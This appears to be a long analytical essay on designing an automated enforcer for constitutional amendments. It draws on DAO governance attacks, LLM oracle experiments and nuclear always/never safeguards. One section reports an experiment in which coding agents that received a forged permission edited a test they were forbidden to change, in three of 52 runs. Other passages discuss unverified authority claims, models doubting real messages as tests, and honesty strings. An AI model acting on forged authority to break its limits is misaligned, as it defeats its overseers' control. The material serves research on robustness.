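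On this view, the code is the whole agreement, and everyone could read it before depositing money. If someone can later cancel a result because the programmers meant something else, the losers of any vote will make that claim. The argument has some force, and it resembles the reason for applying Estonia's gambling tax as parliament mistakenly wrote it.

But Estonia's parliament could correct its mistake within months, while Beanstalk's members could not vote their money back. Beanstalk's founders called the attack a crime. In a summary quoted by The Paypers, they blamed the lack of a "flash loan resistant measure" of voting power, so the code did not implement the rule they had intended. The vote by Mango's members is also weak support for Eisenberg, since they needed the money to stay solvent.

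Ethereum's users faced the same argument in 2016, after an attacker took about US$50 million from an organization called The DAO. Most adopted a version of the ledger that reversed the theft. Those who objected kept the original, which still runs as Ethereum Classic. An enforcer that nobody can edit would rule out such a reversal. It should still follow the written procedure, so any protection has to be in that procedure from the start.

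### Twenty-eight attacks, and more in 2026

*SoK: Attacks on DAOs* (Feichtinger, Fritsch and colleagues, 2024) collects 28 incidents. Pahari and colleagues classify 16 of them as governance attacks, meaning that a different governance mechanism would have prevented them. Six of those attacks exploited bugs in the voting contract, and in the other ten the attacker acquired tokens.

Five of those ten attacks failed, and Pahari and colleagues write that in each of the five, a trusted party could veto the proposal or refuse to certify it. That is some evidence that such oversight helps, but ten cases are few, and the list covers only incidents that became public.

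A DAO can also survive without a veto. In November 2023 the members of Indexed Finance narrowly outvoted one attacker. A second attacker had enough votes to win, but the members had already proposed to lock the money away permanently, and that proposal would have taken effect first. That attacker settled for about US$10,000.

Yuan Finance lost money to a hostile proposal that its veto holders could have blocked but did not. In September 2021 an attacker bought 4 per cent of its tokens, passed a proposal that handed over control, created new tokens and exchanged them for about US$280,000. The veto holders did block later attempts on the treasury, presumably because they were watching more closely by then.

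An attack on Compound in July 2024 relied on timing. Members suspected that the attackers held about 325,000 votes, but they had more than 680,000, many of them bought through 29 accounts. The attackers' first two proposals failed. On the third, 82 per cent of the yes votes arrived in the last 34 minutes, and the proposal passed by fewer than 50,000 votes. Compound had no veto at the time and created one afterwards.

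Attacks continued in 2026. Someone spent US$20,200 on tokens and won control of applications holding US$9.5 million, according to White's *Projects on the defunct Neutron chain lose $1.8 million to governance attack*. The operators of Cosmos Hub, a connected blockchain, halted it for about 24 hours to limit the loss. Term Finance lost about US$8.5 million in August, according to Faridi's *Ethereum Based DeFi Lending Protocol Term Finance Suffers Setback* (2026).

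In October a last-minute vote gave an attacker control of Hifi Finance, according to a researcher cited in EconoTimes' *Hifi Finance Vote Gave Attacker DAO Control* (2026). The danger was already visible in data from March 2024. Feichtinger and colleagues found that votes cast at Hifi averaged about 2 per cent of its tokens, that three accounts each held enough tokens to outvote all the active ones, and that nobody could cancel a proposal.

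### Fixing the electorate in advance

A DAO can prevent people from voting with flash-loaned tokens by counting the tokens each person held at an earlier moment, because a flash loan cannot last beyond one transaction. An audit of one voting system, Snapshot X, found that it took this count just before each proposal appeared, so only the proposer knew when to buy tokens. The developers moved the count to just before voting opened, which gave everyone time to prepare.

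This does not stop someone who buys tokens and keeps them until the count. Some DAOs therefore give more votes to people who commit their tokens for longer. *Balancing Security and Liquidity* (Wango, Pu and colleagues, 2025) argues that this leaves newcomers with little say and can entrench long-standing holders whose interests have changed.

Although nobody can borrow a seat in parliament for 13 seconds, a government can create new seats. Suppose that in the opening example only 61 of the 100 members support repeal. If an ordinary law adds 17 seats and the president's allies fill them, repeal has 78 votes out of 117, exactly two-thirds. In 1955, South Africa's government similarly enlarged the Senate from 48 seats to 89 to get the two-thirds majority it needed to remove voters it classed as Coloured from the common electoral roll.

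A government can pack the electorate too, by granting citizenship to likely supporters or removing opponents from the electoral register. The drafter could treat any change to the size of parliament or the right to vote as an amendment, requiring the same majority. The enforcer could then compare the number of seats and the register with the last versions it accepted.

A cut-off date for new voters would also help, but a government that chooses when to propose an amendment can fill the register with its supporters first. An early cut-off would exclude people who have just reached voting age and give more power to whoever controlled the register on that date.

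### Waiting periods

Nine of the DAOs that vote on-chain put approved changes into effect immediately. The others wait one to three days, which lets members who dislike a change withdraw their money first. Most citizens cannot leave a country so easily, so a constitutional waiting period has to be long enough for courts and opponents to act.

For a delay to help, someone must also review the proposals well. Beanstalk's founders looked at the proposals during the 24 hours and missed the danger. According to Wango and colleagues, one proposal pointed to code that the attacker had not yet published, so nobody else could have read it. In 2023 an attacker at Tornado Cash, another blockchain project, won approval for one piece of code and then replaced it with another. An enforcer can prevent both tricks by requiring the full text before voting starts and checking that its hash is the same at the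 end.

In *Binance Security Team Intervenes To Halt Potentially Malicious DAO Governance Proposal Threat*, Faridi (2026) reports that the cryptocurrency exchange Binance spotted a threat to a US$1.2 million treasury with less than 48 hours left. Software can help with such checks. In *Mind the Gap*, Cai, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system that simulates a proposal and uses a language model to look for a passage in the description that justifies each action. In tests it caught 98.3 per cent of mismatches, and about one alarm in five was false. They also identified 69 malicious proposals among more than 10,000 that DAOs had already carried out.

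Delay favours whoever benefits from the old rule, and it slows urgent repairs. Beanstalk kept an emergency route for such repairs, and the attacker used it. A constitution can let parliament pass emergency laws quickly without allowing fast amendments. The drafter could also make any change to the rules for candidates apply only to elections at least a year away. The president could not then rely on a repeal passed a month before nominations closed, and the enforcer would have time to investigate it.

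### Who holds the veto?

A veto can stop a proposal that satisfies every other rule, including one that most voters support. In 2021 a group seeking control of Venus, a lending project, promised US$29 million in tokens to its supporters and won the vote, but the developers cancelled the result. They were probably right to do so, but the same power would let them cancel any change that threatened their own position.

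Beanstalk's founders paused the system after the attack and removed on-chain voting. Members now vote off-chain, and changes need signatures from five of nine key holders. One key holder belongs to the founders' group and selects the others, who are anonymous. Beanstalk warns that there is "no guarantee" that the key holders will carry out the members' decisions. It calls the arrangement temporary.

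Powers meant to be temporary often persist. In *Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols*, Elem and Talmon (2026) compare emergency overrides in blockchain protocols with constitutional emergency powers, and note that Israel has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948. Their review of 705 blockchain incidents found that narrow interventions contained the damage at least as often as broad ones. A body that doubts one amendment should therefore be able to suspend that amendment without suspending parliament.

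In a constitution, the safest veto is probably one that only delays. A court, or a third of the members, could suspend an amendment for six months and require another vote. If a majority still wanted the amendment, it would pass, so an attacker would gain less by bribing or threatening the veto holders. The enforcer should not have a final veto, because it could then block any change to the constitution.

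### Quorums

A quorum prevents a handful of people from changing the rules while everyone else is absent. It has to be low enough that ordinary votes can meet it, and in the DAOs that Feichtinger and colleagues studied, only about 5 per cent of all tokens took part in an average vote. Turnout this low is why an attacker could take over Yuan with 4 per cent of its tokens. A quorum would not have stopped the attack on Beanstalk, because the attacker created enough votes to meet almost any minimum. Officials who add ballots, as they appear to have done in Russia, can meet a quorum in the same way.

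A high quorum lets opponents defeat an amendment by boycotting the vote, even if most people who care about it are in favour. Members can also decide to lower a quorum that gets in their way. Harrison (2026) reports in *Abracadabra breaks its DAO to shut down protocol* that a proposal to close the project passed on its second attempt, after the quorum was cut from 3 billion tokens to 300 million, worth about US$26,000.

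Lowering the quorum may have been sensible for a declining project that could no longer attract voters. In a constitution, a government could weaken the amendment rule this way and then repeal the term limit. The drafter should require any change to the amendment rule to pass under the old rule, including its quorum, and to take effect only after the next general election.

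## Language models as judges of events and claimed authority

Beanstalk's software carried out a hostile proposal because it checked only whether the proposal followed the steps in its code. A language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, can read news reports, compare documents and detect that a supposed donation would empty the treasury. An enforcer built on such a model could gather evidence about an amendment from many sources and judge whether the people announcing it had the authority to do so. Researchers have tested models on both tasks, though mostly with prediction markets and software repairs rather than constitutions.

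### Three models and 1,189 settled questions

In *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution*, Tarun Kota gave three models 1,189 yes-or-no questions that staff at Kalshi, a US prediction market, had already settled. The models were DeepSeek V3, Llama 3.3 70B and a small OpenAI model, identified as GPT-5 Nano in the paper's text but as GPT-4o in its tables. For each question, all three models read the same evidence, up to ten web sources published no later than a day after the question's resolution date.

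Individually, the models got between 81.2 and 82.4 per cent of the answers right. Answering "no" every time would have scored 59 per cent. A majority vote scored 82.9 per cent. Weighting each vote by the model's stated confidence raised this to 83.4 per cent, about 12 more correct answers than the best single model.

The majority vote was wrong 17.1 per cent of the time, because the models tended to fail on the same questions. If each model had been wrong 18 per cent of the time, independently of the others, the majority would have been wrong 8.6 per cent of the time. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.53 to 0.69, where 0 means unrelated and 1 means identical. Llama was also wrong on 77 per cent of the questions that DeepSeek got wrong.

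| The three answers | Questions | Majority correct | Mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unanimous, higher confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 |
| Unanimous, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 |
| Split two to one | 211 | 57.8% | 89 |

If the three models' errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong together on about seven questions. They were wrong together on 114, more than half of the questions the majority got wrong. An enforcer that treated agreement between models as confirmation would have missed all 114 errors.

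Kota proposes automatically settling only the questions in the top row, 47 per cent of the total, and sending the rest to people. This is sensible for small bets. The 97.9 per cent may be slightly too high, because he set the confidence threshold using the same questions he used to measure accuracy. Also, nobody was trying to fool the models. They all read the same sources, so one planted article would have reached all three.

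All three models wrongly answered a question that resembles an enforcer's own task. The question was whether the first budget reconciliation bill to become law before 2027 would cut at least US$800 billion from Medicaid. The sources implied cuts of about US$825 billion, and a bill had become law, but the models answered no because the sources did not explicitly confirm its passage into law. In another case, the sources contained only forecasts of the S&P 500 share index, and the models took the lack of actual prices as evidence that the index had never reached the level in question. Kota required the models to answer yes or no, but he suggests letting them answer that the evidence is insufficient, which would help an enforcer too.

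Stronger models released since then would probably make fewer mistakes on these questions, but some of the shared errors would remain because better reasoning cannot supply a missing source.

### Did debate make the models worse?

In a second version of the experiment, each model could change its answer after reading the other two models' reasoning. Accuracy fell to about 76 per cent. Kota attributes the drop to confident but mistaken models persuading correct ones to change their answers.

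His own counts do not support this as the main cause. Only 88 individual answers changed after the models read each other's reasoning, 45 for the worse and 43 for the better. Even before the debate, when all three models agreed, they were right only 80 per cent of the time, compared with 88 per cent in the version without debate. Something else must have differed between the two runs, so the experiment is weak evidence against debate.

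Exchanging information can help when models can check what they read. In *The Troy Moment*, Zhang (2026) gave teams of three AI agents software problems and a shared message board. Agents usually inspected the code themselves before accepting a teammate's diagnosis. Teams of three different models found a hidden contradiction in 19 of 21 runs, compared with 14 of 21 for teams of three copies of one model. An enforcer can check another model's arithmetic or quotations in the same way, but it can't observe an amendment vote that has already happened.

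### Agreement with UMA on disputed markets

Most of the Kalshi questions had clear answers. In *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?*, Wen, Zhou and Huang (2026) used harder questions from 259 Polymarket markets. Users had disputed these markets, and UMA, the platform's token-based oracle, had then settled them. The researchers asked each of five models every question three times and took the majority answer.

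| Model | Agreement with UMA |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 89.6% |
| Qwen Max | 89.2% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 88.0% |
| GPT-4o | 78.4% |
| GPT-4o search preview | 71.4% |

These figures measure agreement with UMA rather than accuracy. If UMA's voters got a question wrong, as they did on Ukraine's minerals deal, a model that answered correctly would be marked wrong.

DeepSeek's accuracy could depend heavily on which markets UMA got wrong. DeepSeek agreed with UMA on 232 markets and disagreed on 27. Suppose UMA was wrong about 26 of the 259, or 10 per cent, and that every question had only two possible answers. DeepSeek was then right on 258 markets (99.6 per cent) if all 26 mistakes were among the disagreements, but on only 206 (79.5 per cent) if they were all among the agreements.

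Wen and colleagues also told the models to use only information from before UMA's decision. A model with web access could still have come across that decision, which would have raised its score.

Some disputes may have no fact to find. Traders exchanged more than US$200 million over whether President Zelensky would wear a suit before July 2025. He appeared at a NATO summit in a dark jacket, shirt and trousers, and UMA settled on "no". Everyone could see the clothes, so a model's answer depended on how it interpreted the word "suit". The dispute over the Equal Rights Amendment is similar, because both sides agree on how the states voted.

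Wen and colleagues asked four models to predict which markets would be disputed, showing them only the markets' wording and dates. The best model was right 57 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. The researchers conclude that disputes come mainly from unexpected events and conflicting reports. A model's approval of an amendment clause therefore gives drafters little assurance that the clause will work in a real dispute.

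### Chatbots that denied Maduro's capture

A few hours after US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, *Wired* asked several chatbots about the capture. ChatGPT and Perplexity denied that it had happened, and Perplexity suggested that such claims probably came from misinformation. Other chatbots answered correctly. The chatbots that wrongly rejected this real change of power could search the web.

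*Wired* called the errors expected behaviour because the training data for the version of ChatGPT it tested ended in September 2024. CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don’t They?* (2026) disputes this. When its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question on 5 January, it searched the web and answered correctly. The company is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days, so the researchers blame the automated system that decides when a search is worth the time and cost. Their explanation is convincing, though two more days of news coverage would also have made the second test easier.

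Perplexity's spokesperson told *Wired* that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud" and so devoted less computing effort to it. An enforcer should devote more effort to claims that look improbable. Even a genuine repeal would look improbable, so a filter that saves effort on such claims would reduce checking when it matters most.

Designers can require the search and have the enforcer treat its training data as a dated record. This would matter most if operators reloaded the enforcer's original version. ChatGPT's data was about 16 months old when it denied the capture. A reloaded enforcer's data might be decades old and contradict almost any true account of the current government.

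### A false permission and three coding agents

Judging authority differs from judging events because the model has to decide whether the sender of a message had the right to change its instructions. Zhang tested this with seven software repair tasks, each with a real bug and a test that no correct repair could pass. The agent's instructions forbade editing the test, so its only honest options were to stop, refuse or report the problem.

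In some runs the agent also received an unauthenticated message claiming that a person in charge had approved the edit. The original ban remained in place. The agents ran in three settings. The "strict" instructions explicitly put the test outside the agent's scope. The "benchmark" instructions banned changes to tests and told the agent to stop if a test was faulty. The "open" tools included a full command line and text editor, which made a forbidden edit easier.

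| Forbidden edits after the false claim | Claude Fable 5.1 | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.8 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict instructions, limited tools | 0 of 6 | 0 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Strict instructions, open tools | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 | 0 of 2 |
| Benchmark instructions, limited tools | 0 of 7 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 5 |
| All settings | 0 of 20 | 2 of 18 | 1 of 14 |

Gemini undid its one edit on the next turn. In the other 150 runs, without the false permission, no agent edited the test, even after reading that another agent had done so without punishment. The false permission evidently had more effect than the other agent's example.

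The models also reached their decisions differently. Fable rejected the claim because nothing about its source gave it priority over the standing ban, and under the strict instructions it reported the problem to a human every time. Gemini tended to treat the claim as an attempt at deception. With open tools, Sol seriously considered making the edit in five of seven runs and made it in two. With limited tools, it seriously considered the edit in one of seven runs and never made it. Easier editing may explain this difference, but the open tools also gave the agent other abilities.

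These samples are too small to rank the models. If Fable accepted such claims 14 per cent of the time, it would still have about a 5 per cent chance of accepting none in 20 runs.

A more basic limitation is that every permission in the experiment was false. A model that rejected all permissions would have scored perfectly, but it would be a bad enforcer because it could never recognize a lawful amendment. A useful test would include both false and properly authenticated permissions, and report both wrongful acceptances and wrongful rejections.

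### Messages that carry their own evidence

*PCM* (Ghosh, 2026) describes Proof-Carrying Messages, a protocol for AI agents that work together. It is meant to avoid the question of whether to believe the sender. If one agent tells another that a customer's refund has been approved, for instance, the protocol requires evidence for that claim, in three steps.

1. A separate service called the signer records what each agent does, and what people approve, in a log that the agents cannot edit.
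2. An agent that makes a claim attaches the relevant records, with proof that they are in the log.
3. The receiver checks them and marks the claim as proven, unproven or failed. A claim that rests only on the agent's own report can never count as proven.

An agent can use a permission only within its limits. If Alice approves refunds of up to US$200 on order 81 for one hour, an agent cannot use her approval to refund US$500 or to refund another order. If she lets an agent pass the permission on, each agent in the chain can narrow it but not widen it. The receiver also has to check what she approved, since an agent could get her to agree to a harmless request that it had labelled "refund approved". Bybit's signers made a similar mistake when they approved a transaction that was displayed incorrectly on their screens.

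Ghosh tested the protocol on 926 messages, of which 712 made false claims. The receiver accepted 10 of the false ones (1.4 per cent), rejected 626 and marked 76 as unproven. A receiver that checked only the message signature accepted 643, because an agent can get a false statement signed as easily as a true one.

All ten errors involved genuine records of events that later events had undone. In five, the sender cited a program's passing test result, but someone had since changed the code and the program had then failed. In the other five, the sender cited the first version of a file that had since been overwritten.

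The protocol missed Ghosh's target of zero false acceptances. It also proved 76 of 78 honest claims, or about 97 per cent, short of the 99 per cent target. These are still good results, but Ghosh designed both the protocol and the test, and outsiders might find kinds of deception that the test left out.

An amendment can become out of date in the same way. If parliament repeals a term limit in March and restores it in June, the president's allies could send the enforcer the genuine record of the March vote and leave out the June one. The enforcer should check the log for every later change to the same clause, and accept only a recent, signed statement of the text now in force.

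The protocol also relies on an honest signer, so a government that ran the signer could have a false vote marked as proven. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes computers that can certify which program ran on which input. If an enforcer ran on such a computer, outsiders could confirm that it had used the approved model and the stated evidence, but not that its conclusion was correct.

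### What Anthropic asks of Claude

*Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that the AI company Anthropic wants from its Claude models, including how they should treat claimed authority. Claude should assume by default that it is not talking to Anthropic and be suspicious of unverified claims that a message comes from Anthropic. If a user's message contains text supposedly from Anthropic or the business running the app, Claude should normally trust that text no more than it trusts the user. It should treat instructions inside a document or search result as information, not as orders. An enforcer that followed this approach would treat a certificate of amendment as evidence to weigh.

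Claude can be less wary of a request to be more cautious. If a message falsely claims to come from the business and asks Claude not to swear, Claude can comply, because it would do the same for a user. This works for a chatbot because unnecessary politeness does little harm. It would be dangerous in an enforcer, because a forged amendment that barred the opposition's leader from office would also look like an extra restriction. The enforcer should therefore require the same proof for tightening a rule as for loosening one.

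Askell and colleagues also give Claude three questions for judging whether someone is using or gaining power legitimately.

- **Process:** are the methods widely recognized as fair, such as winning an election, or do they involve fraud, coercion, deception or getting around constitutional limits?
- **Accountability:** do elections, courts and a free press still act as checks on the power?
- **Transparency:** is the action open, or does it depend on concealment?

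The first question covers whether the procedure was valid and whether the people taking part were free. The other two would have raised doubts about Pakistan's Twenty-sixth Amendment, whose drafts were kept secret and which changed the courts. Russia's 2020 vote would have done badly on process. But a model can answer these questions only from the reports it receives, and a forger can easily add to them a false description of an open debate and a fair vote.

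They add that laws could change in ways that make harmful concentrations of power more likely, so Claude's support for checks and balances need not depend on the law requiring them. This is reasonable for a general assistant that someone might ask to help with a power grab. It is much harder to justify in an enforcer, which could then reject a lawful repeal because of its likely result. But an enforcer that ignored legitimacy would accept any abuse that followed the written steps, as Beanstalk's contract did. Questions about legitimacy are probably better used to trigger a delay and a court inquiry.

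Askell and colleagues prefer that Claude, when in doubt, raise concerns or decline to continue rather than take drastic action on its own. They note that Claude may lack context, be unable to check claims and be the target of deliberate deception. The same limits apply to an automated enforcer, but if it declines to act, the old rule stays in force. They also acknowledge that training is difficult and that Claude's behaviour may not always match their document.

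### Why a true message can look like a test

Developers routinely put models in invented situations to see what they will do, and Zhang's false permission is an example. An enforcer would need many such tests before anyone could trust it. As a result, a model that knows about this testing has good reason to doubt a real message.

Suppose an enforcer sees 10,000 convincing fake amendments in developers' tests and one real amendment in its working life. Before it looks at the details, the chance that any given message is real is about one in 10,000. If a message contains evidence that is 1,000 times likelier to appear in a genuine case than in a test, the odds that it is real rise to 1 to 10, or about 9 per cent. Such evidence helps less as developers make their tests more realistic.

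Redwood Research's *Being honest with AIs* mainly concerns how people could make credible deals with AI systems whose goals differ from theirs. Such a system faces the same difficulty as an automated enforcer, because people control almost everything it sees and remembers. The piece suggests three remedies, which a company could combine.

- The company never invents offers of a deal, or situations very similar to one, so that the system can take real offers seriously.
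- It chooses a secret or protected phrase, an "honesty string", and never lies to a model in a message that contains it.
- It promises to compensate AI systems that suffer harm by helping people, especially after being deceived.

For an enforcer, the first suggestion would mean never inventing amendments, which would rule out the tests it most needs. The third does not fit well either, because a mistaken amendment mainly harms citizens, and compensating the AI would not help them.

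The honesty string is more promising. In the example above, if no test ever contained the string, its presence would show that the message was not a test. But if it had appeared in one of the 10,000 fakes, a message containing it would have only a one in two chance of being real.

Forethought's *A draft honesty policy for credible communication with AI systems* (2026) turns this idea into rules for a company. The company would promise not to lie intentionally in statements placed between a pair of "honesty tags". Only a few administrators could use the tags. Filters would remove them from everyone else's messages, and a compliance officer would review the logs and publish a report every quarter. The policy makes an exception for the text from which a model first learns language, where false statements may appear between tags. It also lets the company test some models with false tagged statements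 if it can't filter the tags and has trained those models not to rely on them.

Forethought calls the policy a rough note for discussion and identifies several weaknesses. The company controls what the model learns about the policy, so the model might reasonably suspect that the policy is part of a test. Publishing the tags would make the promise more credible but also help impostors. Filtering works only if the company controls access to the model, and it may lose that control once copies run elsewhere.

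Replacing the tags with a digital signature would not fully solve this. Redwood Research knows of no method that would let a language model verify a cryptographic key unaided. The model would have to rely on an outside program to do the calculation, and someone could tamper with that program. An enforcer should probably use such a program anyway, on hardware that several rival parties can inspect, because a signature check is much easier to audit than a model's judgment that a message is real.

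A message about an amendment could be false even if the company is honest, because its staff might believe a forged certificate and pass it on between the tags without breaking their promise. The policy also makes the company a trust anchor, so anyone who controlled the company or could threaten its administrators could announce a false repeal in the most credible form available.

The company's promise never to put false statements between the tags also prevents it from testing how the enforcer would respond to one, even though this is the attack that would gain an attacker the most. The company could train a separate copy to expect false tagged statements and test that, but the copy would no longer behave like the one in service.

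Parliament could reduce the underlying doubt by sending the enforcer more genuine amendments. Each year it could pass one minor, uncontroversial amendment, such as an update to a list of official place names, using the full procedure. After twenty years the enforcer would have seen twenty genuine amendments instead of none, and its operators would know whether it had recognized them.

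## Comparing the cases: wrong acceptance against wrong rejection

For each case, the table lists which of the four questions failed or was disputed, who controlled the evidence, and which error an enforcer relying on that evidence would have made or risked.

| Case | Question | Who controlled the evidence | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal Rights Amendment | Procedure | The Archivist, with Justice Department advice | Either |
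| US election of 1876 | Accuracy, procedure, freedom | Rival state officials | Either |
| Venezuela's gold | Procedure | The British government | Either |
| Russia, 2020 | Accuracy, freedom | Election officials | False acceptance |
| Pakistan, 2024 | Freedom | The government | False acceptance, if the allegations are true |
| Honduras, 2009 | Genuineness | Leaders of Congress | False acceptance |
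| Venezuela, 2024 | Accuracy | The electoral council, until the opposition published its copies | False acceptance |
| Fulton County's ballots | Genuineness, after the search | The FBI | Either, in a later recount |
| IACR election, 2025 | None | Three trustees | False rejection |
| Bybit | Freedom (deception) | Thieves who altered the signers' screens | False acceptance |
| Estonian cards, 2017 | Genuineness | The state and its card manufacturer | False acceptance, then false rejection |
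| Deficit Reduction Act | Accuracy, procedure | Clerks and presiding officers | False acceptance |
| Beanstalk | Procedure | Nobody, since the ledger was public | False acceptance |
| Chatbots on Maduro's capture | None | The chatbots' own search systems | False rejection |

False acceptances outnumber false rejections in the table, but false rejections may attract less attention because nothing visibly changes. The causes are more informative than the counts. People who stood to gain were behind most of the false acceptances. But the Deficit Reduction Act error began with a clerk's mistake, and the Estonian cards were at risk because of an accidental flaw in their chips, with no known case of identity theft. The false rejections came from a lost key, the suspension of weak certificates and a search that software did not run. An enforcer therefore needs protection against opponents who study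 its checks, as well as spare capacity for ordinary accidents.

### When to accept

An enforcer that cannot be certain should compare the expected costs of the two errors. Let *p* be the probability, given all the evidence, that an amendment was legitimately made. On average, accepting it costs (1 − *p*) × the cost of false acceptance, and rejecting it costs *p* × the cost of false rejection. Accepting is cheaper when

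*p* ÷ (1 − *p*) > cost of false acceptance ÷ cost of false rejection.

The left side is the odds that the claim is true. By Bayes' theorem, these equal the odds before the evidence arrived (the prior odds) multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times likelier the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. The rule is therefore to accept when

prior odds × likelihood ratio > cost of false acceptance ÷ cost of false rejection.

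*Likelihood Ratio Tests and Legal Decision Rules* (Kaplow, 2013) derives an equivalent rule for decisions such as whether to license a nuclear power plant.

Suppose one claimed repeal in ten is true, so the prior odds are 1 to 9, and false acceptance would do 20 times as much harm as false rejection. To justify acceptance, the evidence then needs a likelihood ratio above 20 × 9 = 180. Suppose also that a true claim always passes each check and a false one passes one time in ten, so passing a check has a likelihood ratio of 10. Passing two independent checks gives 10 × 10 = 100, which is too low, and passing three gives 1,000, which is enough.

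If wrongly accepting an amendment is 20 times as bad as wrongly rejecting one, the enforcer should accept only when the probability that the amendment is legitimate is above 95.2 per cent (20 ÷ 21). Kaplow suggests that proof beyond a reasonable doubt means a probability of 90 or perhaps 95 per cent. If the two errors were equally bad, any probability above 50 per cent would be enough, and one check worth 10 would suffice.

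The prior odds are hard to estimate because they depend partly on the enforcer's own standards. If it accepts weak evidence, more people will send it forgeries, and a smaller share of claims will be true. Kaplow treats rules that influence behaviour beforehand separately from rules that only govern what happens next, and notes that many real decisions do both. An enforcer's decisions do both, so its designers would have to allow for how forgers respond to the threshold.

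Judges face a similar choice when a plaintiff asks for a preliminary injunction, an order that lasts until trial. In *American Hospital Supply Corporation v. Hospital Products Limited* (1986), Judge Richard Posner wrote that a judge should grant the injunction if the harm from wrongly refusing it, multiplied by the chance that refusing is wrong, is greater than the harm from wrongly granting it, multiplied by the chance that granting is wrong. If the plaintiff has a 40 per cent chance of winning, the harm from wrongly refusing must be more than 1.5 times the harm from wrongly granting.

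An article in reply, *Burying (With Kindness) the Felicific Calculus of Civil Procedure*, called Posner's attempt to quantify procedure "an abomination in theory and practice". Posner himself did not want to force judges into a "quantitative straitjacket", and conceded that they usually cannot put numbers on the factors.

The objection has some force here too, because nobody can measure how much worse a usurped presidency is than a wrongly enforced term limit. But a program that accepts some claims and rejects others already has a threshold, even if its designers never wrote one down. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), on assessing catastrophic risks, points out that rough probabilities are unavoidable when someone has to choose and doing nothing is one of the options. These estimates are most useful for showing which assumptions would change the decision.

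### One attacker behind every check

The three checks were enough only because they were independent. Suppose that when a claim is false, there is a 1 per cent chance that one attacker controls every channel the enforcer uses and can make every check pass. However many checks the enforcer uses, false claims will pass them all at least 1 per cent of the time. Since true claims cannot pass more than 100 per cent of the time, the likelihood ratio cannot exceed 1 ÷ 0.01 = 100.

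| Checks passed | Ratio if independent | Ratio with a 1% shared risk |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 100 | 50 |
| 3 | 1,000 | 91 |
| 4 | 10,000 | 99 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 100 |

The enforcer needs 180, so no number of further checks of this kind will be enough. Reducing the shared risk to 0.5 per cent raises the limit to 200, and four checks then give 196, which is enough.

Engineers know this limit from equipment failures. Jones (2025), in *Common Cause Failures Dominate and Defeat Redundancy*, a NASA conference paper, estimates that common causes typically account for a tenth of all failures, and that adding more than two or three identical units usually gains little. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also found that such failures contribute significantly to safety systems being unavailable at power plants. Jones recommends using different technologies and manufacturers and avoiding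 shared control, power or location. This advice is probably more important for an enforcer than for a spacecraft, because an attacker will look for whatever the enforcer's checks have in common. Similar caution applies to different language models that make the same mistakes.

Agreement can even reduce confidence. *Too good to be true* (Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues, 2016) models police line-ups in which a witness picks out a guilty suspect 52 per cent of the time and an innocent one about 13 per cent. The model includes a 1 per cent chance that the line-up is biased, in which case 90 per cent of witnesses choose the suspect whether guilty or not. If the suspect is initially as likely to be guilty as innocent, three matching identifications give about a 94 per cent chance of guilt, but thirteen give only about 52 per cent. Because witnesses make mistakes, thirteen matching identifications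 suggest that the line-up is biased.

Signature checks are different because a real signature should pass every time, so a long run of passes is no surprise. The effect matters more for human testimony. If every opposition leader who had fought a repeal promptly confirmed it in similar words, an enforcer should consider whether someone had threatened them all or taken over their accounts.

A very small calculated risk deserves suspicion for a related reason. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) argues that such an estimate means little when the chance that the reasoning behind it is flawed is much larger than the estimate itself. The 0.003 per cent chance of forgery under a three-of-seven rule, for instance, rests on the assumption that nothing could compromise several key holders at once.

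### The always/never dilemma

Nuclear planners have dealt with a similar tension since the 1950s. A weapon must always work when a legitimate authority orders its use and never work otherwise. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* credits the political scientist Peter Feaver with naming this the always/never dilemma. Feaver and Geers explain in *When the Urgency of Time and Circumstances Clearly Does Not Permit* that many measures that help meet one requirement put the other at risk. An extra lock can stop a thief, but it can also stop an authorized officer after a surprise attack cuts communications.

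The US Department of Defense's *Nuclear Surety* gives numerical limits for the "never" side. In normal conditions, the chance that a weapon detonates before it receives the proper signals must not exceed one in a billion over its lifetime. In an accident, the limit is one in a million. Modern weapons have two independent switches that block electrical energy from reaching the firing system. One lets energy through only after receiving a pattern that a person must enter, and the other only after receiving a pattern that confirms the weapon is on its expected flight path.

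These switches check different things, human intent and a physical event, so they are less likely to fail together. An enforcer could similarly combine the speaker's certificate with evidence produced outside the speaker's office, such as the signed voting lists held by opposition parties.

On the "always" side, US presidents gave some commanders authority in advance to use nuclear weapons if nobody could reach the president. Feaver and Geers report that up to seven senior commanders held this authority between the Eisenhower and Ford administrations. An enemy therefore could not disable the arsenal just by killing the country's leaders, but each of those commanders could also make an unauthorized launch look authorized to everyone below them. Arceneaux warns that delegating this power early in a crisis increases the risk of unintended use.

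Backup officials with the power to certify an amendment if parliament were destroyed could use that power to fake one. To limit this risk, the enforcer could reject their certificates until the normal channel had sent nothing for a fixed period, and restore the normal channel's authority as soon as it reopened.

Delay is another remedy the two fields share. Winnefeld (2019) argues that an option to delay a nuclear response would make everyone safer, because current US plans allow a response while an attack is still under way. Waiting periods for amendments likewise reduce the pressure to act on the first report.

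The comparison fails in one important respect because an enforcer, unlike a nuclear weapon, has no safe state to fail into. Nuclear weapons contain parts that break in a fire before the protective switches do, leaving the weapon unable to detonate. If an enforcer stops processing amendments, it keeps applying the old rule, and if it stops altogether, nobody enforces any rule.

### Which error is worse?

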